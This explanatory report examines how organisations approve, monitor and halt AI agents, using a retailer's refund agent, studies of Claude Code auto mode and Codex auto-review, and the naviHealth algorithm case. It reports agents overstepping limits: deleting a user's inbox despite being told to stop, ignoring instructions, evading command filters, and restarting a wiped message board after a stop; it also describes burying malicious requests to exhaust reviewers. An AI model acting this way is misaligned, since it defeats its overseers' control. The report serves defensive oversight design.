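Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that sorts actions in much this way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read and search files freely. It may edit files inside the project, because the developer can review and reverse those edits. Web requests, changes outside the project and commands that can run other programs are checked first.

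Colleagues will disagree about how to classify an action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model play three reviewers of different temperaments and label the same 125 actions by a coding agent. The reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement). The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, while the "cautious" reviewer considered 45 safe. Real colleagues may agree more or less, but someone will have to settle their disagreements.

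The owner and any other anchors should set the classes for everybody rather than leave each employee to decide. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities, from testing to security work. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in autonomy and differences between activities only 2 per cent, with most of the rest unexplained. If a company left the decision to developers like these, whether a risky change waited for approval would depend more on whose agent made it than on the kind of work.

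Organisations should also choose approvers who have the right to make the decision, can see the evidence and, ideally, gain nothing from approving quickly. In software work, the developer who set the task usually approves the agent's actions and wants the task finished. At the retailer, the operations director would be a bad choice for the same reason. Where two people must approve, they should not report to the same manager.

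### Enforcing limits in the payment system

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it in the agent's instructions, for example "never refund more than 100 pounds without approval", but agents do not reliably follow such instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

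Zhong and colleagues found that agents had failed to follow instructions in 56 of their 290 reports. In 38 reports, the agent ignored an instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it. In 28, including some of the same reports, the software dropped the instruction from the agent's working text when it condensed a long session. A model that follows instructions more reliably would not prevent this second kind of failure, because the instruction is no longer in its working text.

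Filters that look for forbidden commands are also easy to get round. An agent that cannot use the usual command to delete a file can delete it with a line of Python. Yan tested a more flexible filter, in which an AI model sorted an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When he simulated a ban on each category, the filter missed 14 per cent of the tools that should have been blocked.

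The payment system is a better place for the limit, because every refund must pass through it and it has the exact amount and card number. As Turan puts it, "enforcement is owning the chokepoint". The retailer's payment system can reject any refund that exceeds the price paid or goes to a different card. It can hold requests above 100 pounds until a clerk's account approves them, and the agent's own account must not be able to give that approval. It should also keep the day's running total, since the retailer may run several copies of the agent at once and no single copy has the full figure.

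This protection covers only actions that pass through the system. If the agent can also issue gift vouchers from the marketing department's software, a limit on card refunds does not restrict those vouchers. For code changes, the equivalent place for the check is the deployment system, which can block any release that lacks approval from someone other than the requester.

### When a review is worth its cost

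For actions whose possible loss has a price, a short calculation shows whether a gate is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, c the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake and r the cost of the review. With no gate, the company expects to lose p × L on each action. A reviewer prevents a fraction c of that loss, so the company should ask for approval when

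p × L × c > r.

Suppose a clerk earns 15 pounds an hour and takes 4 minutes to review a request, so each review costs 1 pound. A typical refund is 40 pounds and has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong. If clerks catch half of the mistakes, a review saves 0.03 × 40 × 0.5 = 0.60 pounds on average, which is less than it costs. Reviewing a large refund of 200 pounds with a 5 per cent chance of error saves 0.05 × 200 × 0.5 = 5 pounds on average, five times the cost.

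The number of clerks available also limits how much the retailer can review.

| Requests that wait | Number a day | Staff time a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 pounds | 100 | 6.7 hours | 100 pounds |
| Above 50 pounds | 500 | 33 hours | 500 pounds |
| All | 2,000 | 133 hours | 2,000 pounds |

Each review would prevent an average loss of 60 pence, so reviewing all 2,000 requests would prevent about 1,200 pounds of losses a day and cost 2,000 pounds. The 400 requests between 50 and 100 pounds are a closer call. If they average 70 pounds and 3 per cent are wrong, a review saves 1.05 pounds. The retailer would gain about 20 pounds a day after paying for 27 more hours of work, which few managers would think worthwhile.

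A second approver can catch only the mistakes the first has missed, so her review saves p × L × (1 − c) × c₂, where c₂ is her chance of catching a remaining mistake. For the large refund, if two reviewers work independently and each catches half the mistakes, the second review saves £2.50, which justifies its £1 cost. But she may well relax because a colleague has already agreed, and if c₂ falls to 0.1, her review saves only 50 pence. It makes sense to reserve second approvals for actions where a mistake could lose thousands of pounds, such as refunding everyone who bought a recalled product.

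L should include the harm to a customer whom the company wrongly refuses, which is easy to leave out because it never appears in the company's accounts. The formula omits losses from delay and from good actions that a reviewer stops by mistake. No sensible figure for L exists when the harm is a lapse in medical cover, so the company should then choose the class from the kind of harm before doing any arithmetic.

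### How often reviewers catch a dangerous action

Of the four numbers, c is the hardest to know, and the 0.5 above is a guess. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an attempt to measure it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. As they worked, Claude Code asked them to approve its commands one at a time. Partway through each session, one of these prompts showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

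The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that takes over the approvals, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed. Early in a session the testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5 per cent. This decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests is known as approval fatigue. The automated check's block rate did not change with session length.

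When c is 0.136, reviewing the retailer's large refund saves 1.36 pounds, slightly more than the 1 pound the review costs. The saving rises to 1.70 pounds when c is 0.17 and falls to 50 pence, less than the cost of the review, when c is 0.05. A clerk who spends 4 minutes on each request reaches her fiftieth after 3 hours and 20 minutes. If she started at nine in the morning and tired as the testers did, reviewing the same refund would be worth the cost when she started but not after lunch.

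Anthropic also found that in ordinary use, users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for the work ahead. The company then examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each of these sessions and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

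Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let that product run for longer. It reports that users of auto mode at business customers submit about 25 per cent more code changes. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and they were working outside their own projects with nothing of their own to lose. A developer may read a command more carefully when it would wipe her own work. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably be harder to catch. In the comparison of real sessions, users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

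The study is good evidence that people miss most dangerous commands hidden among many harmless ones, but weaker evidence for any exact value of c. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Yan obtained a much higher figure in an experiment with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and errands, and 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of those 7. Each request described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, and they had only 18 decisions to make. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers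 would welcome.

Only about 1 in 20 large refunds is wrong, and the rate is lower overall. Errors are thus rarer than the unwanted actions in Yan's study, and the retailer's clerks may do worse than his participants. To find out, Shah can use Anthropic's method. She can put some requests with known errors in the queue, make sure none can lead to a payment, and count how many the clerks stop.

Hiring careful people may not be enough to ensure that actions are reviewed before they are approved. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a privileged command. The figure for other developers was 67 per cent, and the difference could be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to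 approve actions this way (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of those who had not). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more prompts without close review. The figures are self-reported, so the true ones could well be worse.

### Attention as a limited budget

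Turan treats a reviewer's attention as a budget that every request draws on. In his model, a reviewer catches everything up to some capacity K and then gets steadily worse. If n is the number of requests she has already answered, her chance of catching the next dangerous action is

c = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K)).

With a capacity of 25 requests, she is perfect up to the twenty-fifth, then loses 2 percentage points with each further request until she reaches the floor of 20 per cent at the sixty-fifth.

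Turan combined this reviewer with an automated guard that scores the risk of each action and sends the riskier ones to her. The guard lets dangerous actions through if it sends her too few, but she approves actions without looking if it sends too many. At a capacity of 25, the best policy was to send her 64 per cent of the actions, and 42 per cent of the dangerous ones still got through. Sending her everything raised that share to 57 per cent.

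An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious request among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless requests gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When it sent 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless requests.

These numbers come from a simulation on 125 deliberately difficult actions, and Turan chose the fatigue curve himself instead of fitting it to real people. He says the finding that extra review becomes harmful follows directly from that assumption. Anthropic's study supports the curve's downward slope but not its starting point, since fresh testers caught 17 per cent of dangerous commands, nowhere near all of them. The practical conclusion still seems sound, because a request about a 15-pound refund makes the clerk a little less likely to notice the problem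 with a 400-pound one later that day.

Standing rules reduced the number of approval requests in Yan's study, but the participants who set them also blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions. One group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them. The average number of requests fell from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group that decided on every action individually. When a request for an unwanted action did appear, they approved it 67 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent in the other group.

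Fatigue cannot easily explain this, because the group with fewer requests was less careful. People who have set rules may feel that the rules already protect them. Yan's design cannot show that, however, and he assigned some of this group after the random assignment ended. For the retailer, the danger is putting most actions in the class that waits for one approver because nobody wants to commit to "act alone" or "never".

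Improving approval requests may do more good than reducing their number. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval requests in commercial products are a single line containing the raw command.

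A refund request should therefore show the clerk the customer's photograph, the date of purchase, the rule the agent applied and the customer's other recent refunds. Wu and colleagues found some support for this. Developers who inspect a line-by-line comparison of an agent's changes were less likely than others to approve without scrutiny several of the most sensitive kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production systems.

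Another option is to have people approve the plan instead of each step. This may explain why Claude Code's users reject so many plans and so few commands. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger, and an agent can depart from a plan after they approve it. Even so, the 14-day limit that led to a customer's faulty kettle being wrongly refused would have been much easier to notice on a one-page list of the agent's rules than in any single refusal. Shah would do well to spend an hour on that list before she asks clerks to look at hundreds of cases.

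### Letting software give the approval

If people are poor reviewers, software could review actions instead. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced an automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how it works. Codex runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent approves or denies any action that would reach outside it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

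Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that they could not lead the check to a bad decision. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage then re-examines it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the user. Anthropic designed the check never to approve some kinds of action, such as sending company secrets to an outside address.

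The check's error rates depend on the test. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped to strengthen the check against artificial attacks, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

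Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves around 99 per cent of the requests it receives. Anthropic takes a lower rate, 97 per cent, as a sign that people are clicking carelessly. The rates are not directly comparable because the two products send different actions for review. Even so, a high approval rate is poor evidence of carelessness when nearly all the requests are safe. A company learns much more from the share of known errors that a reviewer stops.

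The software's response to a problem also matters. In another group in Yan's experiment, an AI model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those 7 actions 46 per cent of the time. Auto mode blocks such actions itself instead of asking the user, but it sometimes blocks something the user wanted.

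Software is the more economical way to check small refunds. An automated check that costs 2 pence is worth running on a typical refund if it catches at least 1 mistake in 60. The retailer should first make sure the check does not share the agent's errors. A second AI model that reads the same faulty 14-day limit will confirm the wrong refusal every time. The check should compare the decision with a separate source, such as the published returns policy.

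### Who answers when an automated check approves wrongly

Suppose an automated check approves a 200-pound refund for goods the customer never returned. Nobody saw the request, so no clerk can explain why it was approved. The check may have produced a reason, but neither it nor the agent can face consequences.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is correct about permissions, because the agent may do nothing that it couldn't have asked to do before. But the swap removes the one person who was supposed to look at the action, so somebody else has to take over her part in answering for it, even though the description suggests that accountability should stay where it was.

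That could be the user who gave the agent the task. Anthropic encourages users to be aware of the remaining risk and to use judgement about which tasks they run this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, does roughly that. He uses automated approval for all his own code but personally checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. It is fair to hold him responsible for that choice, but less fair to hold him responsible for a single command he never saw. The retailer's customers, who are also users in a sense, made no such choice.

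The vendor could be held responsible because it built the check, knows the error rate better than anyone and, in Anthropic's case, turned it on by default. However, a vendor cannot know how much harm a wrong payment or a deleted table would do to each customer. It can answer for defects and for the accuracy of its published figures, but the customer decides whether to rely on the check.

Turan says an organisation should delegate approval only with consent, for specified categories of action, and in a form it can revoke. If someone has consented, there is someone to hold accountable. ITWeb likewise recommends a named business owner with the authority to approve an agent's limits and acceptable risks. This is the most convincing position for an organisation. The owner who replaces a clerk with software answers for that decision and for the errors she could have expected, even though she didn't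 see the individual cases.

If a product update switches on automated approval, a company may acquire an approver that no one there chose or tested. Anthropic says it will email the administrators of its largest customers before changing their default, but that email could easily go to someone in IT who has no authority to accept the risk. The owner should therefore add any automated approver to the register, with its error rate and the date she accepted it.

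She also needs a record of what the check has allowed. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that companies can export Codex's approval decisions to their own logs. Only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many companies would struggle even to tell whether a person or a program had approved an action.

### The refund agent's approval rules

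Shah and the finance director agree on these rules, and the payment system enforces all the limits on money.

| Class | Refund agent's actions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Settle requests up to 50 pounds, after an automated check against the published returns policy | Shah answers for the agent and the check |
| Act and report | Settle requests from 50 to 100 pounds, and list them for the team leader each evening | The team leader may reverse any of them |
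| Wait for one approver | Pay or refuse any request above 100 pounds; settle any request that mentions an injury or a fire; pay a customer whose refunds this month would exceed 150 pounds | A clerk who can see the whole order |
| Wait for two approvers | Refund a whole product line; pay out more than 100,000 pounds in one day | Shah and the finance director |
| Never act | Pay a different card; pay more than the purchase price; change its own rules or log | Nobody can approve these through the agent |

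The daily limit of 100,000 pounds is a quarter above the normal total, so a busy Saturday should not reach it but a fault that doubles every payment will. The rule about injuries and fires applies whatever the product's price, because a burn from a 30-pound kettle is more serious than the loss of 30 pounds.

The requests above 100 pounds take up most of the reviewing time. There are about 100 a day, and they take 6.7 hours to review. One clerk could handle them in one shift, but Shah divides them between two so neither answers many more than 50. About 5 of the 100 will be wrong. If the clerks catch half, they will save around 500 pounds a day, which easily pays for their time, but they will stop only two or three of the day's 60 wrong settlements.

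## Catching errors and exceptions while the system runs

Under the approval rules, the retailer has to find most of the day's 60 wrong settlements after the refund agent has acted. These are exceptions: cases that the agent should not settle alone or has settled wrongly. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund waits a few hours if somebody finds the error the same afternoon. Otherwise, the customer goes without the money and the agent refuses the next refund for a faulty kettle in the same way.

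### Four ways an exception surfaces

The agent may itself pass a case to a clerk, for example when a customer wants to return a wedding present and no order matches her name. This works for situations described in the agent's instructions, but fails when the agent treats a doubtful case as clear. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists fabricated answers and misstated confidence among the weaknesses of language models. In the study *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent compared annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. In 6 of 12 completed attempts, it couldn't find the child price and estimated one. The agent would not have passed on the case of the kettle that failed on its twentieth day either, because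 the faulty 14-day limit gave the agent a definite answer.

A rule or monitor may also raise an alarm, for instance when one card receives its fifth refund in a week. Monitors check every case, day and night, but only for patterns somebody thought of in advance. They also raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 80 per cent of the wrong settlements and 5 per cent of the correct ones. On a normal day it raises 48 true alarms and 97 false ones, and at 4 minutes each a clerk would need almost ten hours to read them.

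Checking a random sample of cases can find mistakes that nobody anticipated, since every case has the same chance of selection. But it easily misses rare errors, and it finds nothing until someone reviews the sample.

Finally, the affected person may complain. Customers know things the retailer doesn't, such as how the kettle broke, but those it wrongly paid will keep quiet, and so will many of those it wrongly refused. American health insurance gives an idea of how many. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. In 2023 these plans denied 3.2 million requests to authorise care. Patients appealed against only about 12 per cent of the denials, although the plans reversed more than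 80 per cent of the denials that patients appealed against. If half of the retailer's 60 daily mistakes are wrong refusals and its customers contest them at the same rate, it will receive complaints about roughly 4 of the 30.

### Who receives an exception

An exception should go to someone who can reverse the decision, with enough evidence to judge it and a deadline before the harm becomes hard to undo. Priya Shah might arrange the refund agent's exceptions like this.

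| How it surfaces | Who receives it | Evidence | Deadline | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent escalates | A refunds clerk | The customer's message and photographs, the order, and the point the agent could not settle | End of the working day | Pay or refuse |
| A monitor fires | The team leader on duty | The latest decisions and the payment system's totals | 10 minutes | Suspend payments |
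| A sample turns up an error | A clerk from another team | The whole case, with the agent's decision hidden at first | Noon the next day | Reverse the decision and report the count to Shah |
| The customer complains | A clerk who has not handled the request | The same, plus the customer's account | Two working days | Reverse the decision and query the rule behind it |

The evidence, like the register's record of actions, should not come from the agent's own report. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues read in the log that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the basket held only two.

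*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests hiding the agent's decision from the clerk who checks the sample. Reviewers who record their own view first are less likely to adopt the machine's answer, and the retailer gains a record of how often the clerk and the agent disagree.

Each deadline also needs a default outcome in case nobody meets it. If a retailer refuses to pay a customer 40 pounds and doesn't answer the complaint within two days, it could pay the money. If someone appeals a decision to end their medical cover, the cover should continue until someone has read the appeal.

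Reversing one decision does not change the rule that produced it. When a clerk overturns the kettle refusal, somebody should search the log for every other faulty item the agent refused under the 14-day limit, because most of those customers will not write in.

### What a daily sample can find

Suppose a clerk checks 50 random cases a day. If a share p of all settlements is wrong, each case she draws is correct with probability 1 − p, and all 50 are correct with probability (1 − p)^50. Her chance of finding at least one error is therefore

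1 − (1 − p)^50.

A reviewer who checks 50 randomly chosen settlements has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one error if 3 per cent of all settlements are wrong, and a 22 per cent chance if 0.5 per cent are. This assumes that she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises half, the first figure falls to 53 per cent.

Shah can learn very little from a single error, because she has accepted a 3 per cent error rate and should expect one or two mistakes in every 50 cases. She needs to know when the rate has risen, and one way to find out is to investigate whenever the sample contains five or more errors.

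| Share of settlements wrong | Chance of at least one error in 50 | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 22 per cent | Almost none |
| 3 per cent | 78 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| 6 per cent | 95 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 99 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 30 per cent | Almost certain | Almost certain |

With this threshold, Shah will investigate a false alarm about once every two months. But if the error rate doubles to 6 per cent, she will take five or six days on average to detect it, and the extra mistakes will meanwhile cost about 13,000 pounds. Checking 200 cases a day, with a threshold of 12, would shorten this to about two days but raise the cost of checking from 50 to 200 pounds a day, which is hard to justify unless the error rate doubles fairly often.

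### When a halt must be automatic

A large fault is easy to detect, so the cost depends on how quickly somebody stops it. Suppose a faulty update makes 30 per cent of refund decisions wrong, and the retailer loses 24,000 pounds a day, or 1,000 an hour if the losses are spread evenly. Stopping the agent within 15 minutes limits the loss to 250 pounds. The daily sample will almost certainly reveal the fault, but by then the loss may have reached 24,000 pounds. If the retailer relies on a weekly report, the loss will be 168,000 pounds.

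The daily limit of 100,000 pounds in the approval rules would not help here, because the agent could pay every request, valid or not, without reaching it. A fault that made the agent refuse valid claims would reduce spending. The retailer needs a monitor that covers refusals as well as payments.

Suppose the agent normally refuses 10 per cent of requests and the faulty update raises this to 40 per cent. The payment system could check each block of 20 requests, which takes about 14 minutes to arrive, and suspend payments if the agent has refused 8 or more. A healthy agent would trigger a suspension about once every 24 days. The faulty agent would trigger one in 58 per cent of blocks, so payments would stop after about 25 minutes on average, with the fault costing roughly 400 pounds. A threshold of 7 would suspend payments sooner after a fault, but a healthy agent would also trigger a suspension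 every four days or so.

Stop authority is the right and the practical means to halt a running system without asking anyone. At the retailer, Shah, her deputy and the team leader on duty all have it. Whether they can act in time depends on how much the company is prepared to lose. If Shah sets that limit at 500 pounds, a fault that loses 1,000 pounds an hour has to be stopped within 30 minutes. A team leader at her desk can probably manage this, but if the fault begins at three in the morning and she arrives at eight, the company will already have lost 5,000 pounds. A preset automatic halt must replace the human decision whenever losses would pass the limit before a person could reliably notice the problem, decide and act. If the harm is permanent, no delay is acceptable and the halt has to be automatic at all hours.

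A false halt does the retailer little harm. An hour's suspension delays about 83 refunds, and most of those customers would hardly notice the delay. In other settings, stopping the agent can do harm, so the organisation has to choose what happens to cases while the agent is off. Refund requests can wait in a queue, but patients' insurance cover should continue while the system that manages it is halted.

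An automatic halt also can stop only the organisation's own systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish an organisation that governs every agent in a process, and so can act on all of them, from one whose agents deal with other companies' agents. If a courier's agent sends false confirmations of returns to the retailer's refund agent, the retailer can stop the refunds but not the confirmations.

### Rehearsing a stop

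Shah's register still records that nobody has tested the stop. A useful test includes the people as well as the switch, and could run like this:

1. Shah and the finance director agree on a quiet hour but do not tell the team leader on duty.
2. An engineer feeds the monitor a copy of 20 decisions with 8 refusals, which sets off the alarm. The automatic halt is off for this part, so the team leader has to act.
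3. An observer notes when the alarm sounded, when the team leader opened it, when she withdrew the agent's access and when the last payment left.
4. The engineer asks every running copy of the agent to pay a test refund, then restarts the copies and tries again.
5. Clerks settle the waiting requests by hand until Shah allows the agent to resume.
6. On another day, the engineer repeats the test with the automatic halt on and nobody at the desk.

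If the last payment leaves 22 minutes after the alarm, a real fault would have cost about 370 pounds, which Shah can compare with her limit of 500. The restart in step 4 matters because a stop may not last, as OpenAI found when its agents rebuilt a message board that staff had wiped. A two-hour halt will leave 167 requests waiting, which at five minutes each is about 14 hours of work for the clerks. The company should find out in the rehearsal whether it has anyone free to do this work.

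Only a person should restart the agent after a real halt. If the system restarts it automatically once the figures look normal, that will probably happen as soon as payments stop, because the agent refuses nobody while it is idle.

### What people miss when they read an agent's work

Most of these arrangements end with someone reading what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web for the user and leaves a trace, a step-by-step record of its actions with explanations and screenshots.

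In the opening study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once. Adding a pizza to a basket went wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, collecting tuna recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium comparison in 10 of 12. Participants often missed small errors that changed the result. Only three noticed that the agent had guessed the child's price, and none of those three reached the correct answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

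The researchers then tested three summaries of the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. The participants' explanations are more informative. Many who accepted a wrong answer said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price at one of the steps.

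In the last study, the researchers built the specification into a new display and compared it with the original. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers, two of them wrong, with each display.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when participants correctly identified an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
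| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small improvement in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers.

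The study had so few participants that its estimates are very uncertain, and a larger one might find that the new display helps or harms accuracy. The largest effect was the rise in confidence about wrong answers, but it too could be close to zero. Participants could also do the task themselves in a browser, which several would not bother to do in daily life, so everyday checking may well be worse. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements encouraged false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

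A clearer screen could make the retailer's clerks faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors. Shah should test any new display on cases with known mistakes and ignore how much the clerks like it.

### Too much to review and too little practice

Volume makes all this harder. While a clerk spends 4 minutes on one case, the refund agent settles five or six more. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing agents is more demanding than checking a single prediction, because the reviewer must follow plans, tool choices and messages between components that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a failure. An organisation can pay for enough reviewers to keep up with a steady stream of refunds, but they could not keep up with a burst of activity that is over in minutes.

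According to Mitchell and colleagues, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of automation" (1983) that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness of the situation needed to take over. Operators are then least prepared when the system fails and the organisation depends on them. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

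Suppose, for example, that engineers reduce the refund agent's error rate from 3 to 0.5 per cent. The monitor used to raise 48 true alarms and 97 false ones, and will now raise 8 true alarms and about 100 false ones. A clerk who once found a real mistake in every third alarm will find one in every thirteen, and may well read them less carefully. She will also settle fewer difficult requests herself, so she may not recognise a mistake.

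Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper concerns chatbots, essay writing or people's own reports of lost concentration. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This difference explains why the task is harder but doesn't establish that people cannot learn it. They accept that better tools would help but doubt that tools alone will be enough. The studies of agent traces give some support to that doubt.

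Their remedies include breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and having staff regularly do the work without AI. The last suits the retailer particularly well. If each clerk settles 20 requests a week unaided, the clerks stay in practice and can still do the job when the agent is off.

### How a target undermined the check at naviHealth

Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time cannot provide an independent check if her employer penalises her for disagreeing. The best-known allegation of such penalties concerns nH Predict, an algorithm from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. It compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of nursing-home rehabilitation she will need.

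Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a medical news site, investigated the algorithm in 2023. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces the opening of their series, which describes an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, a different company, stopped paying.

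According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the length the algorithm projected, and later lowered the limit to 1 per cent. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* describes employees under pressure to match the predictions almost exactly or face dismissal.

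The target applied to stays overall, but it still left very little room for judgement. If 20 patients were each predicted to stay 16.6 days, the total would be 332 days, and 1 per cent of that is just over 3 days. A single patient who needed four extra days would break the target unless another left early. The target also made it impossible to assess the algorithm's accuracy from its results. If staff end stays when the algorithm predicts, its predictions will look nearly perfect whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

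UnitedHealth told the reporters that the algorithm was only a guide. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the company says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria, and that the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care. This may be accurate about who signs each decision, but it does not address the reporting about targets, because a director can formally make every decision and still have strong reasons to follow the algorithm's estimate.

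Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026), which recounts the case from the side of one patient, Carol Clemens, reports that she could not eat, talk or walk when the insurer decided that further rehabilitation was "not medically necessary". In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred most of the claims, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can consider whether the company kept that promise.

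The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) shows what an organisation may have to disclose when someone disputes whether its reviewers really made the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about the algorithm's goals and whether its makers had designed it to replace physicians' judgement. The company also had to produce pay, performance review and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend care, and name the members of its AI Review Board. UnitedHealth objected to some requests because they rested on the "faulty premise" that the algorithm makes coverage decisions. The court left that question for later and did not require the company to disclose the algorithm's source code or data.

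The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the algorithm nH Predict in 2019. Because both were introduced together, the figure doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

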